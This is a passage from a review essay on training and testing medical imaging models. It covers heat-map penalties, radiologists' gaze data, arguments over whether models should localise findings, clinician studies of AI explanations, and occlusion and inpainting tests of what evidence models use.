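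Training ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with the same procedure reduced its accuracy from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent and the correlation between its heat maps and human attention from 0.39 to 0.11. The procedure was supposed to raise that correlation, so the result shows that it did not suit this network. But it provides little evidence about what would happen to a convolutional network that did learn to match people.

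### Gains from outlines

The best recent case for penalising heat maps comes from Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*. Their penalty uses Grad-CAM and compares the average heat inside an object's outline, α, with the average heat outside it, β:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (β − α)

Researchers trained six kinds of network on breast ultrasound images and on pictures of pets and flowers. Average accuracy was higher with the penalty than with ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. For one network on the ultrasound images, accuracy rose from 71.9 to 83.8 per cent.

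The heat maps also became more faithful. When Hundal and colleagues removed the hottest pixels first, the networks lost confidence faster than those trained in other ways. Several differences between the tests could explain why this result is better than the one Dembinsky and colleagues found. Hundal and colleagues penalised Grad-CAM maps instead of input gradients, and they did not plant a shortcut that competed with the object.

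But the team's comparison makes it doubtful that the location of the heat produced the gains in accuracy. They trained a second set of networks towards regions proposed by CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with text. Those regions were so poorly placed that the networks' heat maps overlapped the real objects by only 2 to 13 per cent, compared with 34 to 81 per cent for networks trained on the outlines. Accuracy was still about the same, with the outlines giving the higher average in nine of the 18 combinations, the CLIP regions in eight, and one tie.

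An attention penalty can help a network for reasons unrelated to where it directs the network's attention, such as by making a small training set harder to memorise. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit may be better heat maps, with smaller gains in accuracy that depend on the task.

An older model for breast masses was better suited to benefit from outlines. In 2021 Alina Barnett and colleagues at Duke University introduced IAIA-BL, which classifies the edge of a mass by comparing parts of the mass with parts of masses in its training images. Radiologists had marked the relevant part of some of those images, and training penalised the model for finding its matches elsewhere. The team reported that IAIA-BL classified edges no less accurately than an ordinary network.

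IAIA-BL calculates its prediction from the same comparisons it shows the doctor, so its highlighted areas are harder to move without affecting the prediction. An outline also suited the task, because the evidence about a mass's edge is mostly at the edge. An ordinary network that looks for signs of risk throughout the breast would have neither advantage.

### Radiology models that use gaze

GazeX, the chest X-ray model whose predicted gaze resembles that of radiologists, learned from recordings of five radiologists before its developers trained it to write reports and answer questions. According to *Seeing Through Experts Eyes*, it made fewer errors than a version of the underlying model without this training. Removing any one of three gaze-related parts of the training made its findings less accurate. It also had the highest reported score for clinical accuracy on a collection of X-rays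 not used in its training.

These results are evidence that the gaze training as a whole helps, but weaker evidence that the exact places where radiologists looked matter, because the recordings also link each sentence of a report to a part of the chest. A model could learn from those links that an enlarged heart is in the middle and that escaped air collects near the top of the lung, but it could also learn this from an anatomy textbook. The score on the unfamiliar X-rays comes from a comparison with other teams' models, which differ from GazeX in more than their use of gaze.

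*FixationFormer* (Beckmann and Risse, 2026) uses gaze as an input. The model receives an X-ray together with a list of a radiologist's fixations, including where each one was, when it started and how long it lasted. This isn't explanation supervision, because nothing penalises the model's heat map. A radiologist also has to look at every new image before the model can make its full prediction.

The table shows its accuracy on three sets of chest X-rays. "Image and gaze" is the simpler of two ways of combining them.

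| Data set | Gaze alone | Image alone | Image and gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, pneumonia or heart failure | 60.0% | 81.5% | 84.1% |
| Pneumothorax or none | 79.2% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| REFLACX | 50.6% | 64.9% | 70.1% |

Adding gaze helped on two of the three sets of images. It did not help on the pneumothorax images, where the gaze-only model learned nothing and always gave the more common answer.

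On the first data set, a model given the radiologist's gaze but not the X-ray made the right diagnosis 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. The radiologist's eye movements must therefore reveal something about the diagnosis. A radiologist who suspects a disease tends to look at more places and for longer, so part of the benefit of gaze may come from inferring the radiologist's opinion rather than learning where the evidence is. The gain was largest on REFLACX, where the labels came from the same radiologists whose eye movements were recorded.

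Gaze also helped more when the model had less training on relevant images. When Beckmann and Risse replaced an image network trained on chest X-rays with one trained on everyday photographs, gaze raised accuracy on the first data set from 64.5 to 72.9 per cent. A developer with plenty of X-rays may therefore gain less from recording where radiologists look.

### Why radiology studies disagree

Studies of gaze in radiology have reached opposite conclusions, sometimes with the same images. Neves, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) reviewed 60 of these studies in *Shedding light on AI in radiology* and blamed the disagreement on differences in how researchers process gaze data, which networks they use and what task they set.

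Three studies used the same set of about 1,000 X-rays. In the first two, the network had a shared first part that fed two branches, one that predicted the diagnosis and one that mapped where the radiologist had looked. The maps became more like the radiologist's gaze, but the diagnoses got worse, and one of the teams concluded that gaze was not worth the effort of collecting it. In the third study, Watanabe and colleagues kept this design but added a penalty on the heat map of the shared part, and gaze improved the diagnoses.

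Neves and colleagues suggest that in the first design, the map-drawing branch could learn to imitate gaze while the shared part stayed almost unchanged, so the gaze training would not improve the diagnosis. This fits the wider evidence that a model can produce a human-looking map without using it. But their explanation doesn't account for why the diagnoses got worse, and the one successful repair, on a small data set, could be partly due to chance.

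How researchers choose the final version of a model can affect its measured accuracy more than gaze does. Beckmann and Risse retrained an earlier gaze model, GazeGNN, on the same data set. Its accuracy was 82.9 per cent when they stopped training where it did best on the test images, as the original team had done, but 71.0 per cent when they chose the stopping point using separate images. That 12-point difference is several times the gain from gaze in their own model. When studies choose the final version differently, readers can easily mistake the effect of that choice for a benefit of gaze.

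Many of the recordings also come from very few people. *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning* (Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 31 studies, at least nine of which relied on a single radiologist. A model trained on one person's gaze may learn that person's routine along with whatever experts have in common. If the model is then tested against the same radiologist's gaze, a good match could come from either.

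### Controls for a claim of benefit

To claim that a model improved because it learned where experts look, researchers need to compare it with a model that had the same extra training but with the wrong gaze. They can do this by pairing each image with the gaze recording from another image. This shuffling preserves the amount of gaze data and the tendency to look at the middle, but breaks the link between the gaze and the image. If the model trained on shuffled gaze is just as accurate, as it was when Sarch and colleagues required a step for every fixation, any improvement did not come from where people looked in each image.

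In medicine, it is better to shuffle gaze recordings among patients with the same diagnosis. Experts' recordings for healthy patients differ from those for patients with pneumonia in ways that reveal the diagnosis, so real gaze could outperform randomly shuffled gaze for that reason alone. If the benefit remains after swapping recordings between two patients with pneumonia, it probably came from these hints or from the usual location of the disease.

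A second control replaces the recorded gaze with a map of where radiologists typically look, fitted to each patient's chest. The REFLACX radiologists spent most of their time on the lungs and heart, and a model might benefit just from learning to focus on those organs and ignore lettering at the edges. A developer could get that benefit from a simple outline of the chest, without an eye tracker. Shuffled recordings test this less well because another patient's lungs may be in a slightly different place.

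The third requirement is a test on images from another hospital. Viviano and colleagues found that penalising gradients outside the region made almost no difference to the detection of enlarged hearts when the training and test data had the same mix of hospitals, but raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.74 when the mix was reversed. A test at the original hospital could therefore miss a real benefit. It could also make a good method look harmful, because a model that stops using a shortcut loses accuracy wherever the shortcut still works. The researchers should choose λ and the stopping point before they see any images from the new hospital. They should also use the same images to test the versions trained without gaze, with shuffled gaze and with typical gaze.

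## When experts must point to a finding, and whether models must

Even if training a model to look where experts look does not make it more accurate, a hospital might require it to do so, because it requires something similar of radiologists. A radiologist who recommends a biopsy has to say where the needle should go.

Doctors need a more precise location for more invasive procedures. *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening* (Román, Castells and colleagues, 2016) describes Norway's screening programme, in which two radiologists independently give each breast as a whole a score from 1 to 5. If either gives a 2 or higher, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman. A recalled woman has a physical examination, more imaging, ultrasound and, if necessary, a needle biopsy, which needs an exact target.

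In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how people arrive at an idea from how they justify it to others. A radiologist might sense that a mammogram looks wrong, search it for longer than usual, and find a small mass. The feeling prompted the search, but the mass justifies the biopsy, and a colleague can assess the mass without knowing about the feeling. Evans and colleagues, whose experiments showed how much radiologists pick up in half a second, write, "No one would suggest that diagnosis should be based on these first glimpses."

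The radiologist's outline is part of the justification, so an overlap test compares one person's justification with an estimate of how a model reached its score. A model can meet the radiologist's standard more directly by giving a location as part of its answer. A biopsy can then show whether the answer was right, regardless of the heat map.

### The case for requiring a match

Most alarms in screening are false, and a model's mistakes are easier to catch when it marks a location. If it marks a lymph node, a radiologist can recognise the node and dismiss the alarm in seconds. With only a score, the radiologist has to search the whole breast without knowing what to look for.

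A claim about a specific spot is also easier to refute. If a needle reaches the marked spot and the pathologist finds no cancer, the claim was probably wrong. A claim that a woman is at raised risk is almost impossible to refute from her case alone, since most women at raised risk never develop cancer. A patient who wants a second opinion can ask another doctor to look at a particular spot, but can do little to contest a risk estimate.

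Another reason to ask more of a model than of a radiologist is that radiologists differ in what they miss, so a second reader can catch some of the first reader's mistakes. If hundreds of hospitals use the same model, they all get the same mistakes. If the model's marks keep landing on lettering at the edge of the image, they could expose such a fault early.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for demanding reasons from models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), but her argument does not support the overlap test. She objects to explanations that developers add to a finished model, and wants them to build models whose reasoning people can follow directly. An added explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so the explanation must sometimes be wrong, and the user can't tell when. A heat map also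 shows where a network responds but not what it does with that part of the image.

Rudin co-wrote two models of this kind, IAIA-BL, which compares the edges of breast masses, and AsymMirai, which compares the two breasts. She argues that such models often need not be less accurate. IAIA-BL supports this claim, but AsymMirai had a lower AUC than the opaque model it simplified, so a hospital that required it would give up some accuracy.

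Oversight also depends on someone using the marks to check the model. A June 2026 article in *The Lancet*, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), argues that human review of medical AI often becomes a quick approval because reviewers are short of time and trust the software too much. A heat map that highlights the expected place could lead them to approve even faster.

### The double-standard argument

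Several writers object that medicine does not hold its other tools, or its doctors, to this standard. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Theories about why a treatment works have often turned out to be incomplete or wrong. London concludes that hospitals should prioritise careful tests of accuracy for a specific use over explanations.

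John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that it is unfair to demand a more detailed account of a decision from an algorithm than from a person. When we ask a judge or a doctor to explain a decision, we expect reasons, not a description of what happened in their brain. People's accounts of their own decisions can also be inaccurate.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam object to the explanations themselves in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021). The hot area of a heat map on a chest X-ray contains many features, and the map does not show which one mattered to the model. Doctors tend to assume it was the feature they would have used. The three recommend deciding whether a model is safe by testing it thoroughly, and they see heat maps as a way for developers to look for faults,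 not to justify one patient's diagnosis.

Others have replied that a good record is not always enough. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) accept that a reliable model can justify believing a result, but argue that a doctor needs further reasons to act on it. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, answering Zerilli's group, argue that algorithms should sometimes meet higher standards of transparency than people. Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning (2022) propose that hospitals and developers explain why a doctor should rely on the system in a particular setting, instead of explaining each output.

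Medical practice supports the double-standard argument only in part. Hospitals trust radiologists partly on their record. Brennan and colleagues cite an Australian accreditation standard under which a screening radiologist should read at least 2,000 cases a year. But even the best radiologist in a programme can't order a needle biopsy without saying where the needle should go, so asking a model that reports a cancer to show where it is holds both to the same standard.

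Requiring a model's heat map to match an expert's gaze is a double standard. Hospitals accept radiologists' reports without checking where they looked. Many radiologists would fail such a check, because the spot they look at most over a whole reading often lies outside the region they go on to mark.

Doctors also do not always need to point to a finding before ordering a scan. The American Cancer Society recommends yearly MRI scans for women whose lifetime risk of breast cancer is about 20 per cent or more, which doctors can estimate from family history alone. A well-tested risk score from a mammogram could justify an MRI in the same way. Requiring a model's attention to overlap with experts' would rule out that use, but could still pass a model that had learned to produce convincing attention maps.

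### Women recalled without a cancer

The most direct evidence for acting on a suspicion that a radiologist can't locate would come from women whom radiologists recalled without being able to say why. Brennan and colleagues say such women have 1.4 to 6.6 times the risk of large, aggressive cancers, but the two studies they cite covered false-positive recalls in general, without reporting these women separately. A false-positive recall is one where the radiologist asked for more tests, for any reason, and the tests found no cancer.

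Román and colleagues studied 1.9 million women in Denmark, Norway and Spain. *Increased Risk of Developing Breast Cancer after a False-Positive Screening Mammogram* (2015), by Louise Henderson and colleagues, used American records. The table compares the later risk of women who had a false positive with that of women who had a negative result.

| Women with a false positive | Relative risk of later cancer |
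|---|---|
| Román: whole follow-up | 2.01 |
| Román: at the next screening | 3.95 |
| Román: two screenings later | 2.51 |
| Román: three or more screenings later | 1.25 |
| Henderson: radiologist advised more imaging | 1.39 |
| Henderson: radiologist advised a biopsy | 1.76 |

The 1.4 probably comes from Henderson's 1.39. The 6.6 appears neither in Román's paper nor in the abstract of Henderson's, and Román's team did not analyse tumour size. A later cohort study, *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result*, found a greater increase in risk for tumours of at least 20 millimetres.

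Some of these women already had the cancer when radiologists recalled them, and the follow-up tests missed it. Román and colleagues cite estimates that this explains from 24 to 75 per cent of the later cancers. It would also explain why the risk was highest at the next screening. But missed tumours should be found within a few years, and some of the extra risk lasted longer. The later cohort study found that the risk in the recalled breast was highest in the first four years. A smaller clue from the same study is that the risk in the opposite breast stayed raised over the long term. A tumour missed in one breast can't explain a new cancer in the other, so some of these women were probably already more susceptible.

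Radiologists may have sensed that susceptibility from the whole image, as Evans and colleagues tentatively suggest. Henderson instead thinks that radiologists saw suspicious findings that are markers of future cancer, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *False-positive mammograms may indicate increased risk of breast cancer later* (2015). Those findings could have had definite locations. Román's team had no data on where the suspicious finding or the later cancer was, so their study can't show which interpretation is right.

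The studies do support watching these women more closely. In Román's data, screening found 3.19 cancers per 1,000 women per year after a false positive, compared with 1.73 after negative results only. An extra 1.5 cancers per 1,000 women a year could be a reason to encourage regular screening but would not justify a biopsy with no target.

Brennan and colleagues suggest a way to study suspicion that a radiologist can't tie to a place on the image. The radiologist would see each woman's mammogram for half a second and rate it before reading it normally. If it looked abnormal at a glance but normal on the full reading, a second radiologist would read it. Following these women for several years would show how much the first impression adds when there is no finding to justify a recall.

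### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

If pointing to a place made models safer to use, clinicians who saw heat maps should more often follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Few experiments separate the effect of the map from that of the advice. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, for example, reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with Grad-CAM maps. But the radiologists always saw the scans without the maps first, so a second look could account for some of the improvement.

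Xu, Hu and colleagues, including Ghassemi, ran a better-controlled comparison in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). They randomly assigned people to see an AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous. The AI was right about 10 of each person's 12 images. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

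| Shown with the prediction | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Heat maps made little difference compared with the prediction alone, and they did not help people notice when the AI was wrong. Written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, so their overall benefit depends on how often the AI is right. If the effects stayed the same, people would do worse with written explanations than with the prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58 per cent.

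In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors named skin diseases from photographs. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5 per cent of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points, and seeing it with a written explanation raised it by about 18. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but the difference between the two forms of assistance was not statistically significant.

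Wrong predictions hardly affected accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' expertise. The difficulty of the task could also explain it, because doctors who would usually have answered wrongly anyway had little accuracy to lose. Heat maps raised the doctors' confidence by about 3 percentage points, while the prediction alone had no significant effect on it.

Annotations on the image look more useful in a study of brain scans. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees to look for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. Everyone read each scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Participants lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following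 wrong advice. The annotations made them less likely to ignore correct advice and helped most with the harder cases of bleeding.

The study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. According to Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84 compared with no AI. For a reader who is right 80 per cent of the time, that would raise accuracy to 88 per cent. But the odds figure combines the effects of the annotations and the advice, and leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong. The advice was right 80 per cent of the time, so participants had four times as many chances to ignore good advice as to follow bad advice. With a less accurate model, following bad advice might have been the bigger problem.

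Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested such a model, which was right about only 12 of 21 sets of bone X-rays. Ninety-four radiographers and students saw its heat maps and then its diagnoses. This feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the model was wrong, even though a misplaced heat map should have helped them notice the error.

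An explanation can also help users on average but make some of them less accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 per cent accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7 per cent when they also saw explanations. Thirty-four of them improved and 20 got worse.

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies and found a similar pattern. Heat maps often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that used example cases or medical concepts had more support.

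Showing people a model's record may help more than showing them its reasons. In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in five ways. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing its results on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. To see why, suppose a model is correct for 95 per cent of women with fatty breasts and 70 per cent of women with dense breasts. If a fifth of women have dense breasts, its overall accuracy is 90 per cent, which understates its accuracy for the first group and overstates it for the second.

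### Matching the demand to the claim

How much a model should have to show depends on what it claims and what a doctor would do as a result. Let *p* be the chance that a woman has cancer, *B* the benefit of acting if she does, and *H* the harm of acting if she doesn't. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or:

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system, recommends early follow-up imaging for a finding with up to a 2 per cent chance of cancer, and a biopsy for more suspicious ones. A 2 per cent threshold implies that the benefit of finding a cancer is 49 times the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. A radiologist's half-second impression with a d′ of 1 would pick out a group of women of whom about 0.7 per cent have cancer. That is too low to justify a biopsy, and the impression doesn't locate anything to biopsy. But it could justify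 a second reading, which takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time and does the woman no physical harm.

| The model's claim | Possible action | What the model should have to show |
|---|---|---|
| There is a cancer here | Biopsy | An exact location, and a record of how often tests find cancer at the places it marks |
| Something is wrong in this breast | Second reading or more imaging | Which breast, and a record of how often further tests find cancer |
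| This woman is at raised risk | Earlier screening or MRI | No location, but a record of how many women with similar scores develop cancer |

A model may report a cancer and mark a place where the radiologist sees only normal tissue. The mismatch is a good reason not to biopsy that spot, but not necessarily a reason to ignore the score. If women with such mismatches develop cancer often enough, the hospital could treat the result as a sign of raised risk and offer an MRI. The mismatches that Koch and colleagues counted among interval cancers can't show how often that happens, because a hospital would also need to know how many women had similar mismatches and stayed healthy.

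## Testing what evidence a model uses

A model's past accuracy may not hold after a hospital buys a new scanner. It probably will if the model's scores depend on tumours, but it may not if they depend on the old scanner's style of image. Researchers can test what the scores depend on by changing part of the image and running the model again, which is more direct than using a heat map.

| What the model sees | Comparison | How to read the result |
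|---|---|---|
| An image with the lesion covered | The same image with an equal area of normal tissue covered | If covering the lesion lowers the score more, the model uses the lesion. If the score barely changes, the rest of the image is enough |
| The lesion alone | A patch of the same size and position from a healthy person | If the AUC stays close to that for whole images, the lesion is enough. If it drops a lot, the model needs the surroundings |
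| A normal image with a lesion inserted | The same image with normal tissue inserted in the same place | If only the lesion raises the score, the model responds to lesions. If both do, it responds to the editing |
| The healthy breast of a woman with cancer | A breast from a woman without cancer | An AUC above 0.5 means that something besides the visible tumour separates the groups. An AUC near 0.5 means that the test found no such signal |
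| A lesion-free patch from a woman with cancer | A patch from the same place in a woman without cancer | If patches from many places give an AUC above 0.5, the signal is spread out. If only patches near the tumour do, the tumour is probably affecting the tissue around it |

These tests can show which part of an image matters to a model, but researchers need other checks to tell whether that part contains a sign of disease or a shortcut.

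### Covering the lesion

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 452 chest X-ray cases in which a radiologist had drawn a box around a finding. They asked the models whether that finding was present, so the right answer was always yes. Most were vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and reply in words. RAD-DINO, an image network with a simple classifier added, served as a reference.

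The team then placed a black rectangle over the box, or over an equal area in either a far corner or a matching position, usually the mirror-image spot on the other side of the chest. The table shows how many of each model's correct answers changed.

| Model | Marked region covered | Matching position covered | Far corner covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
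| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

All four models used some of what was in the box, but most of their correct answers stayed correct without it. Another model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question, so it was right about all these X-rays and no rectangle changed its answer.

Covering the matching position in the other lung changed more answers than covering a corner, perhaps because the models compare the two lungs or because some patients had disease on both sides. For oedema, which often affects both lungs, covering the matching position changed 33 to 58 per cent of the three vision-language models' correct answers. A good comparison area has to be free of the disease as well as equal in size.

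Another test rules out one explanation for RAD-DINO's result, that the model ignored the X-rays. When the team replaced a patient's X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, RAD-DINO changed about 60 per cent of its correct answers. Evidently it used the image but often relied partly or entirely on areas outside the box.

Covering part of an image can also reveal the answer. Hiding the heart changed only 1 per cent of RAD-DINO's correct answers about enlarged hearts. A box drawn around an enlarged heart is about as wide as the heart, so the model may have judged the heart's size from the black rectangle.

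In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect glaucoma from eye photographs that showed only the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. When they enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones, the network's AUC rose to 1.0 because it had learned to use the size of that area. Researchers can reduce this problem by masking the healthy images with the same shapes and sizes as the glaucoma images.

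Researchers can also cover parts of an image without knowing where the lesion is. Viviano and colleagues divided each image into a grid of 15 by 15 cells, blanked one cell at a time and recorded how much the model's output changed. This can reveal evidence that nobody thought to outline, such as a letter in a corner. It works poorly when the signal is spread across the image, because blanking one cell leaves the other 224 in place.

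### Keeping or inserting a lesion

Showing a model only the lesion tests whether the lesion is enough for a diagnosis. If researchers know what the shortcut is, they can show the model that alone as well. Dembinsky and colleagues did this with their pictures of clothing and calculated:

preference for the object = accuracy on the object alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

A network that correctly classifies 70 per cent of items from the clothing alone and 30 per cent from the shortcut alone has a preference of 40 percentage points for the clothing. In a real X-ray, researchers often don't know what the shortcut is or can't separate it from the anatomy.

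Sourget and colleagues trained networks to recognise five conditions from full chest X-rays, then tested them on images with the lungs hidden and on images showing only the lungs. For every condition, the networks did better with the lungs hidden. A radiology resident, by contrast, found only 2 of 35 cases of disease in the images with hidden lungs.

This is strong evidence that the networks used information outside the lungs, but some of that information may not be a shortcut. Hiding the lungs along their outline leaves the heart visible, and a doctor would look there for cardiac enlargement. Fluid around the lungs can also extend beyond the outline.

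Inserting a lesion tests whether it raises the model's score when the rest of the image stays the same. The method in *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) can blend a real abnormality, including its calcifications and radiating lines, into a healthy mammogram. It can also be used to put a removed lesion back and check whether the score returns to roughly its original value. The score may not return exactly, because the restored lesions differed slightly from the originals.

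*RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits real chest X-rays to test whether models use shortcuts. Its results suggest that models trained to recognise several diseases at once may use one disease as a clue to another. An insertion test can expose this by adding signs of one disease to an X-ray and checking whether the scores for the others rise.

### The opposite breast and lesion-free patches

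The opposite-breast experiment that radiologists did works much the same way for a model. *Artificial intelligence in mammographic phenotyping of breast cancer risk* reports that an early network, trained and tested on images of cancer patients' healthy breasts and of matched healthy women, had an AUC of 0.61 in one database and 0.57 in another. Brennan's radiologists had a median AUC of 0.642 after a half-second look, though at different images.

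*Predicting Breast Cancer Risk Using Radiomics Features of Mammography Images* uses the same design with measurements of whole-breast texture. It notes that a woman's two breasts share her genes, her exposure to oestrogen and her way of life. The researchers also chose equal proportions of left and right breasts for the two groups. Otherwise, a model could have separated the groups partly by side.

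For the patch test, researchers would copy the experiment in which Evans and colleagues showed radiologists patches of breast tissue measuring 256 by 256 pixels. A model built for whole mammograms may handle such patches badly, so a fair test usually requires training a network on patches. The patches should come from the same positions in both groups, and all patches from one woman should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the network could learn to recognise the woman.

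The researchers would then calculate the AUC at different distances from the tumour and in the opposite breast. They could also add up the scores from several patches to see whether the whole breast provides more information than one patch.

A scanner's style is also spread across the image, so a network that relies on it would pass the patch test too. Patches of black background are a good extra control. If the network can separate cancer patients from healthy women using patches without breast tissue, it must be using something other than the disease.

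### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers can extend the covering test to check a whole heat map. They remove the hottest part of the image first, then the next hottest, and record the model's confidence after each step. Poolpol and colleagues removed 5 per cent of the image at a time. If *p*(*q*) is the model's confidence after removing the hottest share *q* of the image, the result is the area under the deletion curve:

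deletion score = ∫₀¹ *p*(*q*) d*q*

A low deletion score means confidence fell quickly, so the heat map ranked important areas first. An insertion curve starts with an empty image and restores the hottest parts first, so a high score is better. Some researchers combine the two scores, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score.

These scores measure faithfulness without needing a region marked by experts, but they favour models whose evidence is in one place. Suppose two models each give an image of eight equal patches a confidence of 0.8. The first gets all 0.8 from the lesion patch, and the second gets 0.1 from each patch. Both have perfectly faithful heat maps, but the first scores better.

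| Source of the model's confidence | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| The lesion patch | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| All eight patches equally | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The second model's scores look worse only because its confidence changes gradually. The curves are therefore better for comparing heat maps of one model than for comparing models. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels were sufficient along that sequence of images.

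### The problem with covered images

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that deleting part of an image is a suspect test of what evidence a model uses, because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. If a black square in the middle of a mammogram changes the model's score, the cause may be the strange appearance of the image rather than the missing evidence.

Poolpol and colleagues showed how much this can matter by calculating deletion scores for their breast MRI classifier, a vision transformer, using four ways of removing patches. They compared several heat-map methods, two of which are in the table, with removing patches in random order.

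| How patches were removed | Random order | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below any real brightness | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 |
| White, far above any real brightness | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 |
| The scan's own lowest brightness | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 |
| Left out of the transformer's calculation | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 |

The heat maps seemed little better than a random order when patches were blacked out, but both were clearly better than random when the transformer skipped the patches altogether. The extreme black patches probably disrupted the model so much that their location hardly mattered.

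Skipping patches works only for transformers and similar networks. For other networks, ROAD is a partial remedy that takes little compute. It estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise. This avoids a hard-edged block, but a large filled area can still look unnatural.

### Filling the gap with realistic tissue

A more ambitious remedy is to replace the lesion with tissue that looks normal. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) does this with an image generator trained only on healthy mammograms, and expert readers' assessments indicated that the results were consistent with real mammograms. The researchers used the images to train classifiers, which then detected more cancers, but the same images could also be used for testing. However, the generator may fill the gap with the texture of a healthy woman's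 breast, which would remove part of any signal spread across the breast along with the lesion.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used filling-in to test nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The images included colonoscopy frames, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and brain scans. For each of 219 lesions, the team made one image with the lesion erased and another with an equal area of normal tissue refilled by the same software. They then calculated:

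sensitivity to the lesion = share of erased images denied − share of control images denied

An answer counted as a denial if the model said the finding was absent or referred the case to someone else. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that always gives the same answer or reacts only to signs of editing scores 0.

The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They correctly reported the finding on 83 to 89 per cent of the images that contained a lesion, but they also reported it on 41 to 62 per cent of the images with the lesion erased. None reported a finding on a plain grey image, so they were not guessing from the question alone.

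Imperfect erasing caused some of the errors. Two specialists, each reading the kinds of image they knew, still saw the finding on 16 of 36 erased images, and the models reported it on 65 per cent of those. But the models also reported it on 43 per cent of the 20 images where the specialists no longer saw it, so visible traces don't explain all the errors. The models may have responded to the surroundings, to traces too faint for the specialists to see, or to the editing itself.

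Realistic filling-in therefore needs expensive expert checks and a control edit for every erasure, and it can still give misleading results. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images of this kind, and its sensitivity score reached 0.76. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without, it scored 0.24, the same as before this training.

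### Retraining and naturally lesion-free images

Another remedy is to train a new network on covered images, so that the covers no longer differ from what it saw in training. Poolpol and colleagues describe a benchmark that removes the pixels a heat map ranks highest and retrains the network on what is left. Several heat-map methods did little better than a random ranking in that test.

Retraining is slow, since each way of covering the images needs its own network. It also doesn't show which evidence the original network used. If the new network does well, that shows only that the rest of the image contains useful information.

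Sourget and colleagues retrained networks on chest X-rays with a rectangle hiding the lungs. The new networks had an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia, so the rest of the image was evidently informative. The team also had to run the original networks on the covered images to find out whether those networks used the rest of the image.

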